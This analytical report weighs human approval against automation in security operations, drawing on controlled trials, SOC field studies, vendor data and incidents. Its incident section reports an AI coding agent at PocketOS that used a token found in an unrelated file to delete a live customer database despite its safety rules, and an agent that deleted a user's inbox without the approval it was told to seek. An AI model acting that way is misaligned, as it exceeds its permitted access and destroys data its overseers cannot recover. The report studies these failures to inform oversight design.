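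These figures are probably optimistic for low attack rates because the table is based on the assumption that analysts stay equally alert as attacks become rarer, which the prevalence effect makes unlikely. An agent's precision also falls when attacks are rare. For example, an agent might wrongly flag 5% of harmless emails and have 80% precision when a fifth of reports are malicious. If only a twentieth were malicious, its precision would drop to about 46%, and analysts would see more false alarms than attacks.

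Wrongly closing a report is harder to notice and undo than wrongly quarantining an email, though it sounds safer because it doesn't change anyone's mailbox. If the software quarantines the payroll provider's tax notice by mistake, one of the forty recipients may ask where it went, and an analyst can restore it. But when the software wrongly closes a report of a phishing email, the message stays in forty inboxes and the company has dismissed its one warning. The employee who reported it probably won't click the link, but the other 39 might, and reopening the report won't help once someone has typed their password into the fake page.

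So the product requires approval for quarantine, which is easier to reverse, but allows automatic closing of reports, which is riskier. This makes some sense, since harmless reports take up most of the analysts' time. But a company that accepts automatic closing can't consistently argue that automatic quarantine is too dangerous because the agent might be wrong.

The trial doesn't show that automatic closing is safe for other alerts. Microsoft has extended the agent, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, such as signs that an intruder has taken over an account by trying common passwords. Dismissing a genuine alert of this kind could leave the intruder with access to the account.

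An agent can also dismiss an attack because its searches found nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attacks. With each of five existing approaches, 97 to 208 of the attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing, and agents that retrieved no records at all often dismissed the attack. The paper's own system had empty searches in only ten attack investigations and missed seven attacks in total. It retrieved some records before every decision on an attack, which would be a sensible minimum for any tool that closes alerts automatically.

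### Strangers reading someone else's email

The analysts in Bono's trial judged email sent to a company they didn't work for. They couldn't look up a supplier or ask a colleague whether a message was expected. This may be why the control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, and the trial probably underestimates what a company's own analysts would catch as a result.

Other features of the trial probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. A fifth of the emails were malicious, compared with about 12% in the original set, and analysts reviewed only 25 emails, so they had little time to get tired or grow used to an agent that was nearly always right. The invented mistakes were also on emails that the agent had classified correctly. The attacks it misses in practice presumably look more genuine, so people are likely to miss more of them too, which is the problem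 of shared blind spots that Ghanem warns about.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in a good result, but the paper also reports a finding unfavorable to the product, that analysts missed many more attacks when the agent was wrong. It gives enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

### Which explanations help analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, seeing four alerts with each kind of explanation.

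| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Changed their answer after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| "What if" panel | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The "what if" panel showed what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's address weren't on a list of known threats. This gives an analyst something specific to check. For a storage bucket, the panel might show that the tool wouldn't recommend closing it if anyone outside the company had read from it in the past year. An analyst who knows that partners collect files every quarter would then see that the tool had missed their access.

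The combined version did slightly better than the "what if" panel, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both did significantly better than a written reason alone, which people read quickly and novices sometimes accepted uncritically. This result is useful because most generative tools provide written reasons.

The study is weak evidence on how many AI mistakes reviewers catch. Nobody worked without the AI, and the accuracy figures combine alerts the AI got right with alerts it got wrong, so a better explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow good advice. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the study's design recommendations preliminary because the sample was small.

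### Analysts who were only thresholds

The simulation by Chowdhury and Tanvir described earlier also tested the effect of showing analysts misleading confidence scores. It used fixed rules in place of human analysts. One rule escalated any alert with a score of 50% or higher. Another represented an analyst who trusts raw scores too much, and escalated only alerts with a score of 70% or higher.

The stricter rule increased missed attacks from 23,693 to 32,490 with one detection model, but only from 27,400 to 27,509 with the other. The researchers attribute the increase to overconfidence caused by the display, but the increase follows from the threshold they chose. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show whether a confidence score would make an analyst behave this way.

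Their proposed design also escalates alerts that the model is unsure about, as a safety measure. This can't have affected the results, because it covers alerts with a 45% to 55% chance of being an attack, and the cost rule already escalates everything above about 9%. The improvement they report must therefore come from the lower threshold and the corrected probabilities. They have designed a 40-person study to test the displays, but describe it as future work.

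### From verdicts to fixes

Microsoft's earlier trials of Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, included questions about remediation. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 novices and 147 professionals and gave half of them the assistant. Professionals who had it were 7% more accurate overall and 23% faster after adjusting for accuracy.

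On the questions about appropriate remediation steps, the assistant made novices 43% more accurate but barely changed the professionals' scores, and it slowed the professionals down by 26%. Edelman and colleagues suggest the slowdown occurred because the assistant often took over 20 seconds to open. The software has changed so much since then that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

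In a later trial, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) and Dropzone AI, which sells an AI agent for security operations centres, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts with or without Dropzone's agent. People with the agent finished 45% faster on an alert about unauthorised access to an AWS storage bucket and 61% faster on one about a series of failed logins.

The accuracy results are less clear. The press release says that people with the agent were 22% and 29% more accurate, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% with the agent and 86% without it for the bucket, and 85% and 81% for the logins. Those are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sources may be using different measures.

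None of these experiments measured how many harmful fixes analysts stopped when asked to approve or reject proposed fixes. Most tested whether people could recognise an attack, but an analyst can correctly identify an attack and still approve a harmful fix.

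## What deployed systems show

Few researchers have studied analysts who use AI on real alerts. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset contained evidence from working SOCs. Vendors have far more data, but they mostly publish their products' speed rather than their error rates. The available records still show how people handle AI recommendations outside experiments.

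### What analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and had volunteered to try the model in a browser window.

About 31% of the queries were about commands. Typically, an analyst pasted in a command from an investigation and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about scripts and other code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and made the decision themselves.

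That describes what the analysts did, but they had little opportunity to do otherwise. The model couldn't see the SOC's systems or search the internet, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it whether a customer was under attack. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behavior, such as an attempt to log in without a password, which gave analysts most of a verdict they hadn't requested.

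Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 a day in early 2024. Most analysts used it lightly, but one sent about 600 queries. One analyst stopped using it after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it after apparent errors.

The study didn't measure how accurate the model's answers or the investigations were. Analysts may have used the model more because it was reliable or convenient, or because they had stopped checking its answers. CSIRO, Australia's science agency, plans a follow-up that will compare two years of logs with analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

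### Tools that analysts helped to build

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of two doctoral students who spent six months in a multinational company's security operations center in 2025. They and the center's analysts built three tools based on language models. One drafted explanations of how an incident had happened, one wrote searches of security logs, and one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security vendor.

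Analysts disliked the first version of the search tool. It relied mostly on the vendor's published examples and couldn't read the alert under investigation, so it filled in searches with generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the students added a box for log data and examples from the SOC's own work.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and considered whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took more effort than using it saved. The last consideration roughly matches the cost rule earlier in this report.

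But some analysts relied on the tools where they were least able to check them. One said a tool helped with "things I don't know", and a new recruit regularly began investigations with the incident tool. Mistakes are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject. The recruit may also get less practice at working out a cause unaided, which could lead to the loss of skill Bainbridge warned about.

The third tool drafted emails to the owners of missing computers, then waited for someone to edit or send them. Analysts also had to supply the data by hand because the company's AI governance team hadn't approved direct access to internal systems. These limits came from company policy and the tool's design, not from a measured error rate. The researchers judged the tools by usefulness and continued use, and didn't run a controlled test of accuracy.

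### What happened to 108 drafts

The most detailed record comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, which describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI companion that investigates tickets, the SOC's records of alerts. The companion searches logs, looks up internet addresses in reputation services, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can't change any system, so a failed investigation only wastes time.

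The researchers compared the companion's drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommendation on 69%.

The 69% figure overstates the quality of the recommendations because it includes 38 tickets on which the companion called the alert benign and recommended nothing. Analysts removed the recommended action from 34 of the other 70 tickets. In two of those cases somebody had already taken the action, but an experienced analyst apparently thought the other 32 actions were unnecessary. Most of the 32 were for alerts that the companion had called uncertain. If the companion had been able to act, but only on alerts it called malicious, the number of disputed actions would have fallen to eight.

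Analysts often disagreed with the companion because they knew the university. They closed 26 of the companion's 40 uncertain alerts as benign, and 15 of those involved the same sign of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. Such a tunnel might be alarming at a bank but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. This is a good reason to have a person review the first few such alerts. After that, the SOC could add the exception to the companion's instructions, which analysts were able to edit.

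### When analysts checked, and when they stopped

At first, analysts used the companion for only three tickets in more than four weeks. They normally attached screenshots from the original services to their reports, and they wouldn't rely on a written summary of the same results. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted.

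Use of the companion rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. Other improvements contributed, but the researchers saw the biggest change in attitude when screenshots were introduced. The language model could produce only text, so analysts knew it hadn't invented the images. Screenshots make stated results easy to check, but they don't show whether the companion skipped a search it should have run.

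By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In one follow-up, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from, and it turned out that the model had made it up. The researchers present this as evidence of vigilance, which it is for that ticket. But if an analyst had accepted another invented address without asking, the logs might not show that it was invented.

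The benign verdicts are the most worrying gap. According to the paper's counts, analysts agreed with all 38. The companion may well have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless, but analysts in Bono's trial missed far more attacks when the agent had wrongly cleared them. Even if all 38 verdicts were correct, the underlying error rate could still be almost 8%.

Comparing the companion's verdicts with the analysts' doesn't show how accurate either was, because the analysts read the companion's draft before deciding. They could agree on a wrong verdict, and the analyst wasn't necessarily right when they disagreed. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the companion, perhaps favoring those they expected it to handle well. To measure accuracy, the SOC would need other analysts to investigate a random sample of tickets without seeing the drafts, and the researchers suggest something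 similar.

### Five settings for removing malware

None of these SOC tools could carry out a fix, but Microsoft has offered automatic fixes on laptops and servers for years. When its Defender for Endpoint raises an alert, it examines the machine's files, running programs and settings. It can then remediate whatever it classifies as malicious, for example by quarantining a file. Much of this automation predates generative AI, so it is mainly evidence about removing human approval rather than about language models.

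CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022) lists the five automation levels. The table shows how each level handles a malicious file in each of three locations.

| Level | Temporary folder | Ordinary program folder | Core system folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |
| Semi, approval for all folders | Approval | Approval | Approval |
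| Semi, approval for non-temporary folders | Automatic | Approval | Approval |
| Semi, approval for core folders | Automatic | Automatic | Approval |
| Full | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The middle automation levels divide actions by the likely harm of a mistake, not by the severity of the alert. Removing a harmless download is usually just a nuisance, but removing a file that Windows needs could stop the computer from working. Administrators assign levels to groups of devices, so they could use full automation for office laptops and require approval on payment servers.

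Folders are still an imperfect guide to risk, because the settings limit where Defender acts without approval but don't by themselves limit how many machines one mistake affects. If Defender wrongly flags a common accounting program as malware, it could remove that program from every company laptop without touching a core folder.

Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* explains that at the lowest automation level, automated investigation doesn't run, so there is nothing for a person to approve. Microsoft advises against this setting.

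Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has used full automation by default for new customers since August 2020, unless they have already defined device groups. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Enables Automatic Remediation in Defender for Endpoint* reported that Microsoft also changed the default to full automation for existing customers who had opted into previews. The earlier default required them to approve every fix. In Defender for Business, full automation is preset and customers can't change it, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

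An organisation that has never changed Microsoft's defaults might require approval to delete a phishing email but let its software remove files from employees' computers without approval. According to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*, staff can see completed actions in a central list and undo them.

When it changed the default, Microsoft said that customers with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers with lower levels of automation. This is plausible, since some approval requests presumably sit unanswered. But customers who chose full automation may have differed in other ways, and the figure doesn't count harmless files that Defender removed by mistake. Data on how often customers reverse automatic fixes would be more useful for deciding whether to require approval, but Microsoft doesn't appear to publish it.

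### Faster repairs, according to GitHub

GitHub's Copilot Autofix suggests repairs for flaws in code, and the developer can dismiss, edit or commit each one. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reports customer data from a trial version from May to July 2024. Developers who committed an automatic fix took a median of 28 minutes, compared with 1.5 hours for those who resolved the same kinds of alert by hand. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert their own commands into a database query, the medians were 18 minutes and 3.7 hours.

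These company figures probably overstate the benefit. Developers were presumably more likely to accept suggestions for simple flaws and to fix difficult ones by hand. GitHub's announcement also doesn't give the share of suggestions that developers rejected or the share of accepted fixes that later caused problems. The median time would also fall if developers reviewed fixes carelessly.

In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says that the newer Agentic Autofix repeats the security scan and also runs the project's own tests. He also cites a fix rate for old alerts four times that of people working alone. But that figure comes from the previous version, which only made suggestions, so it isn't evidence that the added tests work.

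GitLab has a product similar to GitHub's. Its *Cut your vulnerability backlog with agentic remediation* (2026) describes an agent that revises its fix if a test or scan fails, then gives the developer its reasons and a confidence score. The fix still needs the same approvals as any other change. GitLab offers three presets that control which severity levels the agent handles and whether it starts automatically. Sorting by severity does little harm here because the agent can only propose fixes.

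Tests like these remove mistakes with little effort and aren't subject to reviewer fatigue, but they don't catch everything. For example, SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot* reports that a change written with Autofix's help introduced a new security flaw in June 2026.

Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) cites a New Relic study in which AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical problems in running systems as code that engineers wrote and their colleagues reviewed. The two kinds of code differed both in who wrote them and in whether anyone reviewed them, so review may account for part of the gap.

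The same article cites a survey by the security company ArmorCode, in which 40% of 200 security and technology leaders named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. Oliveira advises dealing with the riskiest alerts first and expanding only when fixes reduce exposure without breaking too much. That is sensible, but a company can follow this advice only if it tracks what happens after each fix goes live.

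### What happened to Dependabot's updates

An older comparison is Dependabot, which has long opened pull requests for library updates using fixed rules, without a language model. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021) studied its security updates in 2,904 open-source JavaScript projects. Developers merged about 65% of them, often within a day.

When the researchers examined updates from the unmerged 35% by hand, the usual reason for not merging was another change to the same library, such as a newer update that made the proposal obsolete. Only 3.2% of those examined had broken the build, the automated process that assembles and often tests the program. That would be about one in every hundred updates overall, and in those cases the build revealed the problem, not a developer's judgement.

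Neither the severity of the vulnerability nor the risk of a breaking change was strongly associated with how long an update waited. If developers had weighed those risks carefully, riskier updates should have taken longer and urgent ones less time. Many developers may have merged updates when they got around to them. The study doesn't show how many merged updates caused failures later, so it can't establish that the remaining 65% were safe.

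### Why a 93% approval rate is hard to interpret

Approval rates for AI coding agents are higher still. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks permission before it runs a command or edits a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic says users approve 93% of these requests.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (human on the loop), though more interruptions don't prove that they interrupt at the right moments.

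A 93% approval rate could mean that the agent makes good proposals or that users barely read them. With the error rate p, the catch rate d and the wrong-rejection rate f from the earlier cost rule,

**share rejected = p·d + (1 − p)·f**

A 7% rejection rate among users gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different situations could produce it. The table shows three invented examples, each with 1,000 requests and 70 rejections.

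| Situation | Wrong requests | Wrong requests rejected | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users catch every mistake | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Users reject requests at random | 70 | 5 | 65 |
| A worse agent, and users catch only obvious mistakes | 250 | 70 | 180 |

To tell these apart, someone has to find out which requests were right. Suppose a company investigates all 70 rejections and a random 200 of the 930 approvals. It finds that 40 of the rejected requests and 4 of the sampled approved requests were wrong. At that rate, users approved about 19 wrong requests among the 930. The agent was therefore wrong about 5.9% of the time, and users caught about 68% of its mistakes while blocking about 3% of its correct requests.

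The estimate is rough because it depends on only four mistakes in the sample. The company also needs investigators who don't know which requests users approved, since investigators who do know may repeat the users' errors. Planting some harmless test requests with known mistakes would give a second estimate of d, as long as the planted mistakes resemble real ones.

Reading time is weaker evidence because some requests take longer to check than others. One second may be enough to review a request to list the files in a folder, but it is almost certainly too short for a 300-line change. Logs of whether users opened the change would at least identify approvals that couldn't have involved a check. Such approvals are probably common, since some developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey admitted to approving by default.

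### What waiting costs

People who want to remove human approval often argue that attackers are now too fast for it. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the vulnerability has fallen to minus seven days. The negative mean indicates that attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch exists.

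The figure includes only vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and most vulnerabilities are never exploited. It therefore doesn't mean that a typical unpatched flaw will lead to an attack within a week.

A mean can also be negative when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities, nine of them ten days after the patch and the other 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but a company that installed each patch within a week of its release would have fixed nine of the ten before they were exploited.

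Approving a patch faster can't prevent attacks that come before the patch, but it may still protect organisations that the attackers haven't reached yet. Human review is also only one of several delays, since companies test updates and wait for a quiet time to restart their systems. If a patch waits an hour for approval and two weeks for a maintenance window, removing the approval step will barely shorten the total delay.

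The cost of delaying a fix for human review depends on the chance of an attack during the wait and the damage it would do. For example, if a vulnerable library has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of leading to a $500,000 loss, a day's delay costs $50 on average and an hour's delay costs about $2. For the same low-risk update, a company could reasonably drop a review that takes a day and keep one that takes an hour. If attackers were already using the flaw and the chance were 1 in 100 per day, an hour's delay would cost about $208.

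Mandiant's figure is even less relevant to the other everyday fixes, because closing a storage bucket or deleting a phishing email doesn't depend on a patch. For the email sent to forty employees, the harm from waiting depends on how many click the link after the AI recommends deletion but before an analyst approves it. A company can often count these clicks from its own records by comparing the time of each click with the time of the approval.

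## Incidents with and without a human check

Harm from automated changes is easiest to study when it is dramatic, because companies and reporters then explain what went wrong. There are unusually detailed accounts of two cases, one in which an AI agent deleted a company's database and another in which a faulty update crashed millions of computers. The accounts show what let each mistake through, how far it spread and whether a reviewer would have helped, but not how often automation fails.

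### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version that customers don't use. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live customer database at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

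The agent first had to find a token, a digital key that lets software use a service. According to founder Jer Crane's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, and the agent used it to do so in nine seconds.

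Nobody approved the command before it ran. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, didn't require confirmation, and Crane doesn't say in his account whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands. Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they were only text for the model to read and couldn't block any action.

ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from a British accountancy body, says Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. Crane's post doesn't mention this. If the article is right, PocketOS had a human on the loop, but monitoring is little use when an action takes seconds and the person can't undo it.

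An approval request might have stopped the deletion. The command identified the volume only by a code, with nothing to show that it held live data, so a reviewer could have assumed, as the agent did, that it was part of the test version. But the command also contained the word "volumeDelete", and nobody had asked for a deletion. A developer who read it would probably have refused, though one who had already approved dozens of routine commands that afternoon might not have read it.

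### Thirty hours to restore a backup

A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, could have undone it. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, while the API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

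The volume's backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS used a three-month-old copy. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes customers arriving to collect cars on Saturday morning at rental companies that had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

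Railway had a recent copy of the data all along because it keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after its chief executive connected with Crane. Crane had posted a public message to him within ten minutes of the deletion, so PocketOS, which had no useful way to reverse the deletion itself, seems to have spent most of the outage waiting for Railway to use a backup it already had.

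Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that customers now have 48 hours to reverse deletions made through the API. If Railway had made this change a week earlier, PocketOS could probably have restored its own database within minutes.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed, but admits that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious. In either case, a token for managing domains could destroy a company's data.

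The agent's assigned task was low-risk, but its token also permitted riskier actions. The same can happen with a security tool. If a company lets a tool close storage buckets without review but runs it with an administrator's key, the tool may also be able to delete the buckets and take many other actions the company has not approved.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

In July 2024, a file of new detection rules from the security company CrowdStrike crashed customers' computers. The failure involved no generative AI. CrowdStrike regularly sends such files to the sensor that its product, Falcon, runs on each customer's computers, so that the sensor can recognise new attacks without a new version of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file caused the crash.

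In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, and the sensor never looked for the missing value. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific match in field 21. Sensors tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

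The sensor could do this much damage because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's automated validator passed the new rule, but it checked the rule against the same wrong figure of 21 values. Staff had tested the rule type by hand and with automated tests, and they had chosen the data for the automated tests by hand, always with a wildcard in field 21. The human and automated checks therefore missed the same flaw, which is the problem Ghanem warns about. Several earlier rules had also worked in production, though none had used field 21.

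A reviewer on July 19 would have seen a rule that looked valid and belonged to a type with a good record. To reject it, they would have needed to know that the sensor supplied 20 values, which is a lot to expect of someone approving a rule.

None of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis concerns a missing approver. One is that the company should release each rule in stages. It now tries new rules on a small group of computers and widens the release only if no problems appear. If CrowdStrike had stopped after a first group containing 1% of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million.

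Staging works well for this kind of fault because the computers crashed soon after they received the rule. It would help less with storage buckets that partners use once a quarter, because a tool could close all 100 over several weeks before the first partner complained.

CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over where and when they install new rules. A customer would be no better than CrowdStrike at spotting a missing value, but could wait until other companies had installed the rules.

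Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of sensors were online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29, close to the normal level. The faulty file would have been easy to replace on a working computer, but a computer that keeps crashing as it starts can't reliably download a replacement, so a rollback plan has to work on systems that the mistake has already broken.

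### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of failures, drawn from 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, then reviewed the agent's labels.

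Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone.

In 80 reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including six of those 80, the agent asked but its request gave too little information to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" stands for that folder in a command. Even a reviewer who knew what the agent was trying to do could have approved the command.

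These figures don't give a failure rate, with or without human approval, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People post about lost files but rarely about sessions without problems. Popular products also attract more reports, so the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot don't show which is safer.

The reports can't establish whether unapproved work causes more than its share of problems. The 80 auto-approved cases are 28% of the total, which is within the range Anthropic gives for the share of Claude Code sessions that run without approval. But the reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that harmed nobody, and users may switch approval off mainly when little is at stake.

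In the reports that describe recovery, 31% of users could restore their files easily, 29% needed substantial effort, and 40% permanently lost some or all of their data, often because they had no backup or hadn't saved their latest work to a version history. The reports also include leaked passwords, which can't be made secret again.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It asks permission in advance only for sensitive steps, such as reading a private key. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

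The system's designers ran this small test, which shows that a user could reject the last three changes but doesn't establish whether a busy user would. The method also has limits outside files. A tool can't hold the closure of a live bucket in a separate area, because visitors lose access as soon as the bucket closes.

### When approval is only an instruction

An organisation can also think it has a human approval step when it doesn't. ICAEW describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told a personal AI agent called OpenClaw to check with her before acting on her email. In February 2026, the agent started deleting her inbox without asking, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. She had tested it on a dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction.

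An instruction can be lost in a long session because the software shortens earlier text to make room for more. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of instructions lost this way. Microsoft's approval step for email deletions is more reliable because the product itself holds the deletion until someone approves it. Yue could truthfully have said in a survey that her AI needed permission to act.

### Losses from waiting

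All of these accounts describe software that took a harmful action. An attacker can also exploit a weakness while a correct fix waits for approval, but such incidents are less likely to become public, however common they are.

Suppose an AI security tool recommends deleting a phishing email at 9:00, an employee types a password into the fake page at 9:20, and an analyst approves the deletion at 9:45. The company will probably record a phishing incident and send the employee on a training course. To attribute the incident to the approval delay, someone would have to compare the three times and confirm that an earlier deletion would have worked.

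Attributing an attack to a delay in human review is even harder when the fix is a software update. An investigator would need to show that the update was waiting for a person's approval, rather than for a test or a maintenance window, and that it would otherwise have been in place before the attack. A company also has little reason to disclose that it had the right fix in a queue. Outages don't require this kind of investigation, because customers notice them at once and ask what happened.

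A manager who judges by the news will therefore see many arguments for adding approval and few for removing it. Zhong and colleagues' collection has the same bias because they looked for harm done by agents, not harm done by delay. It does include indirect evidence of the burden of waiting. Some users turned approval off because a single session could involve hundreds of requests, so slow and tedious checks contributed to the 80 cases without a human check.

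### What would have stopped them

| Safeguard | PocketOS | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Would have prevented the deletion | Less code in the kernel might have limited the damage |
| Staged release | No help, since there was only one database | Would have limited how many computers crashed |
| Working rollback | Would have shortened the outage to minutes | Would have helped only if it worked during startup |
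| Human approval | Might have prevented the deletion | Probably no help |

The argument for human approval looks weakest in the CrowdStrike incident, because nobody could have seen the fault by reading the rule. It is stronger at PocketOS, because deleting a live database is rare and very damaging. A request to confirm the deletion would take almost no time over a year and would stand out from routine requests. Crane wants such a confirmation, one that an agent can't complete by itself. His other four demands are for safeguards other than approval: narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery times and limits enforced outside the model.

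Permissions were also at issue in a dispute over Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant. ICAEW cites a Financial Times report that Kiro disrupted an AWS cost-tracking system for 13 hours after an engineer let it work on a problem. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning the set of permissions in use, and said the same could have happened with any tool or with manual work. This explanation suits Amazon, which sells Kiro, but it still means somebody set the permissions wrongly.

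A few famous incidents can't establish which cause is most common. Zhong and colleagues counted a broader set of reports and also attributed more of them to the software's controls (218) than to the user's review (105). But their categories overlap, and they were proposing a new control of their own.

Permissions and rollback also depend on people. Somebody at PocketOS stored a token without knowing what it could do, and Railway built an undo for its dashboard but left it out of the API. Checking these safeguards takes expertise and time, but a company can check a tool's token and test its rollback once, then again when something changes, and spend an hour each time. An analyst working through a queue of approvals can't spend that long on each one.

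## How to remove review from a class of actions

IT departments stopped approving some routine changes individually long before AI tools could make them. ITIL, a widely used set of guidance for running IT services, calls these standard changes. They carry little risk, staff understand them well, and a manager has authorised the written procedure in advance. Installing a tested monthly update on office laptops might qualify. Under ITIL, the procedure gets a full risk assessment when someone writes or changes it, not each time staff follow it. Other changes each get their own assessment, which is faster in an emergency.

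A manager who approves a class of actions, such as closing storage buckets, has to decide which buckets belong in the class, how often the tool may be wrong, and who repairs the damage. An analyst who approves a single closure judges only that bucket, usually in a minute or two. The manager can spend a week looking at hundreds of past cases but won't see the unusual bucket that turns up next month, so the definition of the class has to exclude unusual buckets.

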